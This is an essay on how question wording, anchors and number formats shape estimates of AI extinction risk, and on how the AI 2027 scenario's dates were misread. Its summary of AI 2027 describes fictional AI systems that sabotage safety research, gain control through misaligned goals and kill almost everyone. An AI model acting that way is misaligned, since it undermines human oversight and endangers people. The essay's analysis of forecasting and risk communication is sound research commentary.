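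The institute had both asked for answers in the form 1 in X and, before the question, shown people ten events with their odds. These included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The rare events may have worked as anchors, by making tiny probabilities seem like normal answers and giving people something to compare extinction with. The median participant rated extinction less likely than a newborn becoming president.

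The format alone could also have affected answers. Whole percentages stop at 1%, so somebody who thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000 has to write 0.001%, which looks odd and is easy to get wrong. People also come across the formats in different settings, such as percentages in election forecasts and "one in a million" in talk about lotteries. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers sometimes take a bigger X in "1 in X" for a bigger risk. A few participants may have typed an enormous number because they were very worried, although the coin and president examples should have made clear that a bigger X means a smaller risk.

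The median answer for AI was a similar share of the median for all causes in both surveys, at 40% in the first and 50% in the second. This comparison of medians is rough, but it suggests that people had some idea of how AI ranks among the dangers and almost no idea of the overall level of danger.

Researchers could separate the explanations with four groups, showing each format to one group with the rare events and to another with everyday ones, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100 over a lifetime). Until someone does this, neither median should be treated as the public's real credence. An employee of the institute thought that the format would matter less to the experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, since the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even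 an effect a thousand times weaker would change their estimates by a factor of 750.

### Wording among AI researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and gave random groups different versions of some questions. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with a median of 5%. Another group estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, with a median of 10%. The second event is narrower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, but it received the higher estimate. The same thing happened when the Istanbul forecasters read about Poland.

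This is weaker evidence of an error than it looks. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers differ. In the first group, 47% gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% in the second. Random variation alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven.

Framing had a much larger effect on the researchers' answers about dates. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The 69-year gap is hard to justify, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The occupation group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job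 that would be among the last to be automated, which probably brought the hardest cases to mind. Grace and colleagues also told only the task group to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The survey's questions also contained numbers. The survey gave half of the participants fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each. It gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability by the end of each. The forecasts reached 50% for all tasks after 17 years in the first group and after 34 years in the second. Fixing periods instead of probabilities doubled the estimate, although the participants had no reason to think that the figures in the questions contained any information about AI.

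Some of these differences are reasonable. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose you know that one face has a star and two don't, but you can't see the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If they ask whether a star could come up, 4/6 is reasonable, because four faces might have one. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance outweighs randomness in AI risk, and recommends reporting both figures, which it calls belief and plausibility. Someone with a wide gap between the two can honestly give a low number to one question and a high number to a similar-sounding one. That could explain moderate wording effects among researchers, but it is unlikely to explain a 750,000-fold difference.

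### Three futures to choose from

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave a panel of experts three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and plan and book a family holiday. A critic objected that this was already an extremely ambitious future. Calling it slow and offering no slower scenario might have suggested to the panel that dramatic progress was the least they should expect.

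A co-author of the report replied that the question asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that the panel was sophisticated enough to see this. He added that more scenarios would tire participants and worsen their answers, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already arrived. AI systems now often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so that part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious. The critic's point about method still holds, because only a group that saw a different set of scenarios could show how much the labels affected the answers. The reported averages, 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, are consistent with both accounts.

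The critic's other objection led to a correction. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" when looking back from the end of 2030. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it would answer 23%, while expecting most experts not to call the progress rapid. A forecaster who saw a 23% chance that everybody would choose it, and otherwise expected nobody to, might give the same answer. The institute changed the report in December 2025 to say what it had asked, but for a few weeks readers had been adjusting their beliefs to a probability that the experts hadn't given.

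### "Substantial credence (e.g. 5%)"

AI Impacts, where Grace works, unintentionally came closest to testing how an illustrative probability affects people's fear of AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four quick polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated it, and then estimated the probability again. Their initial estimates were high, with a median of 11% and an average of 24%.

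Reading an argument had little effect on people's p(doom). In the main round, 65% of people kept the same number, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, and the arguments for AI risk raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. If people had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15 would have occurred about 6% of the time. One of the eleven arguments was a control, framed as an argument about danger, that only said AI might contribute substantially to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, and it raised p(doom) more than two of them did.

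The argument that experts are worried performed worst. It included the statement that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. A commenter on the post suggested that this example pulled participants' answers down because most had started above 5%.

The arithmetic supports this. Half of the participants started at 11% or more. If everyone moved a tenth of the way towards 5%, which is far less than people usually move towards advice, someone at 11% would drop to 10.4%, someone at 2% would rise to 2.3%, and the average would fall from 24% to 22.1%. That drop of 1.9 points would more than cancel the 1.3 points that a typical argument added, and would put this argument at the bottom of the list.

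The argument may also have come last by chance. With 500 people and eleven arguments, each argument had only about 45 readers, and perhaps 16 of those changed their answer. Another possible reason is that it described no way for a disaster to happen, while the arguments that did best were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. Many people may also distrust experts.

AI Impacts published everyone's answers, so the data could settle part of this. If the 5% worked as an anchor, answers should have moved toward it from both above and below. People who start very high tend to give a lower number the second time anyway, so they should be compared with people who started equally high and read something else. A better test would randomly assign readers to the same argument with "e.g. 5%", "e.g. 30%" or no figure, but it would need far more people. If the average reader moved a tenth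 of the way toward the printed figure, the 5% and 30% groups would end up 2.5 points apart. If individual answers also changed by around 15 points for other reasons, the test would need nearly 600 readers for each version.

If the explanation is right, a figure that the writer regarded as frightening reassured most of its readers. They may have been sensible to move from 11% towards the estimate of better-informed people. But the participants had estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment, and the 5% was for extinction alone, so someone at 11% could have agreed with the experts completely and had no reason to move.

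Participants typed a number, used a slider or pressed a button for a range, and the buttons and sliders affected the results as much as the arguments did. People who used the buttons, which included "under 1%" and "1–5%", started with substantially lower estimates, perhaps because the buttons made low answers look respectable. Sliders made people's estimates move more in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Researchers who see only the average can't distinguish this movement from persuasion.

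In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their p(doom) and 7 raised it, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. A split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, more participants raised their p(doom) than lowered it. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two rounds, so something else may have differed, but the result agrees with the anchoring experiments in which reasons against a number weakened its influence. If the counterarguments did cause the difference, a writer can choose which way the average reader moves by including or omitting objections.

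### Changing the date in the text

A cleaner design keeps the text the same and changes one number. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment of this kind that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to put people out of work, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no forecast.

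Together, the three texts made people somewhat more concerned about technological unemployment, and the dates made little difference. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the texts did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses, and only the 2060 version significantly raised their worry about losing work. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a date two years after the March 2024 survey. Support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation hardly changed.

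If the two dates, 34 years apart, had shifted estimates as strongly as the wheel of fortune did, the 2026 and 2060 groups' estimates would have differed by about 12 years, which would have been hard to miss with some 600 people in each group. A likely reason for the difference is that the survey, unlike the laboratory experiments, never asked people to compare their own estimate with the date. People also know a good deal about their own jobs. The forecasts were sincere and came from experts, so a label can't explain why readers ignored them. In this experiment, the subject of the text affected people a little, but the number in it had almost no effect.

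*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, 87 of whom continued past the reading. Each read one of four randomly assigned texts: an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of AI in the near future; a text by the AI researcher Stuart Russell; one by the computer scientist Bill Joy; or, as a control, a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level systems. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI.

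Their ratings shifted slightly towards concern, but no more than chance could explain, and Aschenbrenner's story did no better than the control. Readers found Russell's excerpt, a plainer argument from a well-known researcher, the most convincing. One expert complained that the assigned reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field concludes that experts have settled worldviews that a short text doesn't change. He may be right, but with about 22 people per text he could reliably have detected only a large effect. He also never asked for a probability, and an expert whose estimate rose from 5% to 8% would probably still tick "agree" beside the same statements.

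### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered a survey both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so these figures are higher than an ordinary p(doom).

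The rise depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. Moving up one range therefore counted as a rise of 10 to 20 points. The experts' fall of 4 points came from two people. The median's rise from 50% to 70% was a move of only one range, so it isn't evidence of a much bigger effect than 6 points.

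The survey had no comparison group that heard a talk on something else. But second thoughts alone should move people in both directions about equally, and here 29 went up and 6 went down, so the evening almost certainly caused the shift. The survey can't show whether people were moved by Soares's arguments, by the company of others who had chosen to attend a lecture with that title, or by a wish to be polite to the speaker. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to be polite but doesn't remove it. Because the survey asked about familiarity only at the end, people impressed by the talk may have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table.

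Confidence also rose, especially among newcomers, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But the experiments on planning scenarios showed that rising confidence is weak evidence of that, and nobody surveyed the Harvard audience again a few weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The study that exposed people to the most argument involved participants who already had firm opinions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum,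 and met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarise the other's view.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Each median changed by about a fifth, so the ratio between them shrank from 250 to about 170. By the averaging formula, the worriers moved 20% of the way towards the sceptics, and the sceptics moved less than a thousandth of the way towards the worriers.

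Even that change was not all due to the debate. Of the six worriers who lowered their estimates, three cited the response of governments and the public to the newly released GPT-4, which they could have learned about without the debate. The organisers had also picked people for their extreme views, and such people tend to give more moderate answers when asked again, with or without a debate. An earlier tournament had much the same result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not materially change the views of specialists or superforecasters.

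Participants could summarise the opposing case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their failure to agree. Much of the disagreement was about time. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worriers' median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, the worriers gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The two groups were more than a hundredfold apart or nearly in agreement, depending on the outcome and the deadline in the question. A worrier and a sceptic arguing over a scenario set in 2035 might therefore think they disagreed about whether AI is dangerous, when they mostly disagreed about timing.

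### Newcomers and experts

Newcomers changed their answers most in the Harvard survey, while experts changed theirs little or not at all there, in Field's survey and in the institute's two projects. Experts may accept only a narrow range of answers, which also limits anchoring, or they may have heard the arguments before and so have no reason to change their minds again. Testing an argument that is new to everyone would distinguish these explanations, since experts should respond to it if familiarity is the reason they changed so little.

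Real events and evidence seem to persuade people whom texts don't. The worriers responded to what governments did after GPT-4, and the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour by real AI systems would persuade them more than theory would. So a scenario may influence experts mainly through the events it leads them to watch for, though neither survey of specialists tested this.

People who are hard to persuade aren't necessarily right. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions with what had happened by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did equally well overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad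 in July 2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3%. On AI progress, people who had moved further towards the more alarmed side would have done better. These short-term questions don't show who is right about extinction, though.

### How 10% sounds outside the laboratory

In September 2026, a p(doom) estimate reached a far larger audience than any of these studies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly supported him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew over 110 million views and an online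 panic followed.

Axios attributes the reaction to a difference in dialect. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Axios says they hear an alarm where researchers had a "probabilistic thought experiment" in mind.

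That is too generous to the researchers, because a thought experiment uses a placeholder number, and Hubinger had said that he earnestly believed his. If he would bet at those odds, the passengers have understood him correctly, since not knowing why a plane might crash is no reason to board it. The alarm was not limited to people who don't understand probabilities. One of the sceptics in the institute's project, whose group's median was about a hundredth of Hubinger's figure, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

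When AI Impacts asked ordinary Americans, their median answer was already 11%, and they had carried on as usual, so the size of the number can't have been what shocked people. They may never have believed it the way they would believe that a plane is unsafe, or they may have been startled to learn that the people building the technology agreed with them. The number of views a post received doesn't show which explanation is right. A poll that asked the same people for their p(doom) before and after that week might have found little change in the number, even if many of them had started taking it seriously.

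## AI 2027: a year in a title and how it was read

Hubinger gave his 10% as a probability, whereas AI 2027, the best-known AI scenario, has a year in its title. Many readers took that year as the date when its authors expected the events to happen, though all the authors thought the events would probably happen later.

### The story and its forecasts

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. According to the project's *About Us*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Scott Alexander rewrote it in a more engaging style. Kokotajlo used to work on governance at OpenAI, and in 2021 he wrote a scenario for the years to 2026 that held up well. Lifland ranks first all-time in RAND's forecasting programme. Given these records, their numbers were informed judgements rather than placeholders, and it was reasonable for readers to move their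 own estimates somewhat towards them.

The story starts in mid-2025 and advances a few months at a time. Lifland summarises it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety research podcast. AI systems get better at coding until, in early 2027, they do nearly all of it at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. China steals the company's model. The systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems, and by December 2027 they are far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Meanwhile, staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research. Someone resigns and leaks a memo to *The New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

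Here the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing. Governments and businesses hand more and more decisions to AI systems whose goals are not the ones people intended, and in 2030 the systems kill almost everybody with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, and its later systems do what people want. Lifland says the authors wanted to show what success might look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. Both endings follow from the same events in 2027, so the second ending didn't give readers an alternative date.

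The authors also published forecasts on subjects such as computing power and the goals AI systems might have. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland says this forecast mainly explained the authors' reasoning and did not determine the story's dates, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

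The forecasts were much less precise about the date than the title. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the forecasting company FutureSearch compares results from one of the timeline models. Lifland's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2028, with an 80% range from 2025 to after 2050. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the forecast, had a median of 2027 and a range from 2025 to 2044. FutureSearch, which had been asked for independent estimates, had a median of 2032 and a range from 2026 to after 2050.

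### What the authors believed in April 2025

Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". It explains that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began but had since moved to 2028. The authors kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. (The authors define AGI as AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.)

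Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly. Kokotajlo was more confident, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 40%. On either estimate, AGI would probably not arrive by then, but the chance was high enough to justify serious preparation.

Kokotajlo could think 2027 the most likely year and still expect a later date because the two statements use different summaries of the same beliefs. The mode is the single most likely date. The median is the date by which there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. Here are the invented beliefs of an imaginary forecaster:

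| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | |

Her mode is 2027, the single year with the highest probability. Her median is 2030, the year in which the running total passes 50%. She also thinks there is a 77% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape because the event can't happen in the past but could happen decades from now, and those late possibilities make the median later than the mode.

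If this forecaster wrote a story, she would probably set it in 2027, her mode. If a journalist asked when to expect AGI, she might give her median, 2030. Suppose a disappointing year makes her push every date in the table back by one year, so that her mode is 2028 and her median 2031. A newspaper that compared the year in her story with her new median would report a delay of four years, although her forecast had moved by only one.

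### The retreat of January 2026

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new model of AI progress released at the end of that year, reported that improvements to the model had moved the median for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later. Newspapers reported this in January as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The headline in the magazine Inc said the same expert had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027. In the AI 2027 scenario itself, AI systems kill people in 2030, and in only one of the endings.

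The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that several articles implied it had been confident about 2027, and that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post had compared its old mode (the single most likely year) with new figures based on medians. The same newspapers also mistook the date on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although it was based on Lifland's assumptions, as noted on the page.

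The date on the website was a third kind of summary. The authors calculated it by setting every input of the model to its median. They warn that this date can differ significantly from the median of many simulated futures, in which the inputs vary together. A careful reporter could therefore have found at least three correct dates for the same event.

Under the authors' convention that a bare year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from mid-2028 to December 2030. Comparing mid-2027 with December 2030 instead gives about three and a half years. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but mixing up the statistics exaggerated Kokotajlo's change by about a year. Presenting a 40% chance as a firm prediction was a bigger error, because a reader would then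 think the authors had been proved wrong when they had only become less worried about the near future.

The authors accepted part of the blame because they had not prominently published their new mode or old medians. They added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's figures first. In a comment on GreaterWrong's copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of them reported writing to the contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied making a mistake.

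Specialist readers made a similar mistake. On LessWrong, the post *My AI Predictions for 2027* disputed the scenario's timetable, and someone replying on behalf of the authors wrote that "we actually all agree" that it would take longer than 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the name had led people to focus on dates more than the authors had expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median.

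Calling the story the authors' "best guess", a phrase Manuel copied from the website, probably didn't help. In everyday speech, a best guess is what someone expects to happen. A mode is a best guess only for someone who must name one year and gets no credit for coming close.

None of this shows how far AI 2027 changed what readers believed about AI. Lifland's impression is that many people came to take an early arrival more seriously, but nobody surveyed readers before and after they read it. Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests that a date in a text does little to change when people expect AI to affect their own lives. So the title may have misled people more about the authors than about AI. That matters because people who think the authors promised AGI in 2027 may stop listening to them if it doesn't come.

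### Dates that moved both ways

During 2026 the authors' AGI forecasts moved back towards 2027, the year in the title. The table shows their median dates. The April figures apply the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
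| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April change came mainly because AI systems had improved at long coding tasks faster than the authors expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and clarified what the dates meant. They acknowledged that they had left this unclear, with some of them forecasting what would happen and others what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Since then, their forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

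The most abrupt change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. They also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author.

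Their main evidence was a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7). Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

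Such surprising evidence should change a forecast a good deal, though it also suggests that something was wrong with the model. How much the dates should have moved depends on METR's figures. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard the test questions were assumed to be, and that METR withheld from the public version the evidence that growth in computing power didn't explain the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues also used simple extrapolations of other trends, which mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

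The Chinese headline, which means "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", again presented a revised forecast as a retraction, though this time the newspaper described the change accurately. A reader who saw only the headlines would have thought that Kokotajlo predicted 2027, gave it up and then returned to it. In April 2025 he thought AGI was slightly less likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. Early in 2026 he put the probability at about 20%, according to AXRP, and by November the authors' estimates ranged from about one in three to two in three.

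The ranges in the August update were a steadier guide than any median. They were for an automated coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
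| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A company would presumably automate its programmers no later than its researchers, so a superhuman researcher in late 2027 would fit all three forecasts, though somewhat early for Lifland and Halstead. Someone who remembered only Lifland's median of January 2030 would have thought in November that he had abandoned his forecast.

### False precision

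Critics of AI 2027 have two complaints about its precision. The first is that the story is too detailed. It specifies which country steals the model, when, and what the AI systems want. Each detail makes the whole story less probable, though it may make it feel more likely, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul. The second is that the forecasting models turn guesses into dates that look like measurements.

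Lifland concedes much of the first complaint. He told AXRP that the authors tried to make the major developments as likely as they could, but had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For example, they put the probability of AI systems having the goals described in the story at about 10–20%. He still thinks a specific story is worth writing, because readers can say which part they disagree with, and those who agree can decide what to work on.

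He also argues that a writer who always chooses the most likely event will produce an unlikely story. In his example, something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, so a writer who picks the more likely outcome every month will never include it. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. A story with no extraordinary events would therefore be less realistic, even though any particular extraordinary event would look far-fetched. Lifland thinks AI 2027 should have included more of them, but says that this would have given critics more to attack.

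This is a good defence of strange events in general, but it doesn't help readers decide how likely any one of them is. AI 2027 could have marked the goals in the text as a 10–20% guess, so that readers who found them implausible would not have rejected the rest for that reason.

The complaint about models is harder to answer. One of them extends a trend that METR measures, the length of the coding tasks AI can do. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a system's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If the horizon doubles every six months, then going from one hour to 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 11 doublings and five and a half years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes less than three and a half years, and the horizon becomes infinite after five. (These figures are for illustration, and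 the authors' model uses computing power and better algorithms in place of calendar time.)

These two curves are hard to tell apart with a few years of data, but the choice between them moves the date by two years. In the original model, Lifland gave 45% to steady doubling, 45% to doubling that speeds up and 10% to doubling that slows down. In the later model he gave about 90% to doubling that speeds up, because he thinks AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of any length. He told AXRP that setting the shape of the accelerating curve is very hard and that he did it mostly by intuition, though the calculation gives a date to the nearest month.

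The critic who writes as titotal made this kind of objection in detail. Lifland accepted several of the points and changed the model, but thought titotal was too dismissive of this sort of forecasting. The authors also conceded that a graph they had shared on social media did not represent a typical run of their model, which is a serious problem when many people see only the graph. Another critique, *Comments on AI 2027*, criticized the method of starting from a test of AI research skills and estimating how long the remaining gaps will take to close. It argued that such methods have failed before because people discover new gaps once AI closes the old ones. The reply was that earlier tests had more obviously fallen short of what full automation would need.

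It isn't yet clear whether the model forecasts for superhuman coding were better than Lifland's own judgement. One model's median was December 2028, but Lifland put his at 2030 to allow for errors he hadn't found. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but the November update brought the dates forward again.

People can check a detailed story, which is a practical advantage over a vague claim such as "AI will advance quickly". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the story's figures with events and concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the story's pace. At that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the story places within 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%. These estimates are rough, because other ways of averaging the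 same predictions gave 58% to 84% and because they were grading their own work.

AI 2027 also tried to encourage disagreement by offering $100 for each error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Rival scenarios were a promising remedy in the planning experiments, but Lifland told AXRP that he was disappointed by how few good ones people wrote. Most readers therefore read the 2027 scenario without one of similar quality set in 2035.

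### What happens to trust after a miss

Forecasters who publish a single date will usually be wrong. Central banks have the same problem with the forecasts they publish several times a year, and some of them use fan charts, which show the forecast as a line inside a band that widens with time. A 2024 review recommended that the Bank of England drop its fan charts. In *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank working paper, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) then tested how the charts affect the public.

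In the main experiment, 1,600 people in Britain saw 12 years of invented inflation figures and the central bank's past forecasts. They estimated inflation for the next three years and gave a range they were almost certain would contain the true value. They then saw the bank's forecast, either as a bare line or as a fan chart, and could revise their answers. Next, the experimenters revealed the first year's inflation, which differed from the forecast by a random amount, and people revised again. Finally, the bank published a new forecast. Participants earned more for accurate answers.

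At first, people who saw a fan chart ended up about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast for the last year than people who saw only a line. The forecast then missed, which undid the bank's influence on both groups. The share of people within half a point of the best possible estimate for that year rose from 65% to 90% after the bank's forecast, fell back to 65% after the miss, and rose to 84% after the new forecast.

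When inflation missed the forecast by moving away from where the bank expected it to settle, people who had seen a fan chart were 0.05 points closer to the best estimate than people who had seen the line. When the miss was also large and upward, they were 0.25 points closer, about eight times the accuracy they had lost at the start by seeing the fan chart. The advantage appeared only after misses away from the expected level. Averaged over all misses, the two groups did not differ reliably, and after the bank's new forecast they did not differ reliably for any type of miss.

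In a separate sample of 300 members of the public and 75 experts, McMahon and colleagues asked how much uncertainty different charts showed. A bare line contains no information about uncertainty, so the correct answer is that you can't tell. Half of the public said so, and the other half thought the line showed little uncertainty. When asked for the chance that inflation would fall within a certain range, more than three-quarters of the public gave a figure, while nearly all the experts recognised that the line gave them no basis for one. Fan charts raised the share of correct answers among the public from almost nothing to about half, and did not make people worse at identifying the central forecast.

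Fan charts did less to correct people's overconfidence in their own forecasts. Most people's "almost certain" ranges were narrower than the band that contained the middle half of past inflation. For figures that follow a bell curve, a range with a 90% chance of containing the outcome should be about 2.4 times as wide as that band. The average range was about 0.8 times as wide, and seeing a fan chart increased that ratio by only 0.055. People can evidently read the uncertainty on a chart but apply little of it to their own forecasts.

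### How far this applies to a year in a title

McMahon and colleagues did not test scenarios, and their setting differs from that of AI 2027 in important ways. Their bank had a visible record and made the best forecasts possible, whereas AGI will arrive once or not at all, and its forecasters have no comparable record. People in the experiment learned of the miss within minutes and got a new forecast straight afterwards, but readers of AI 2027 would learn of a miss years later, probably from a newspaper. The experiment also measured how closely people followed the forecast, which is only an indirect sign of trust. The sizes of these effects are therefore weak evidence about AI 2027.

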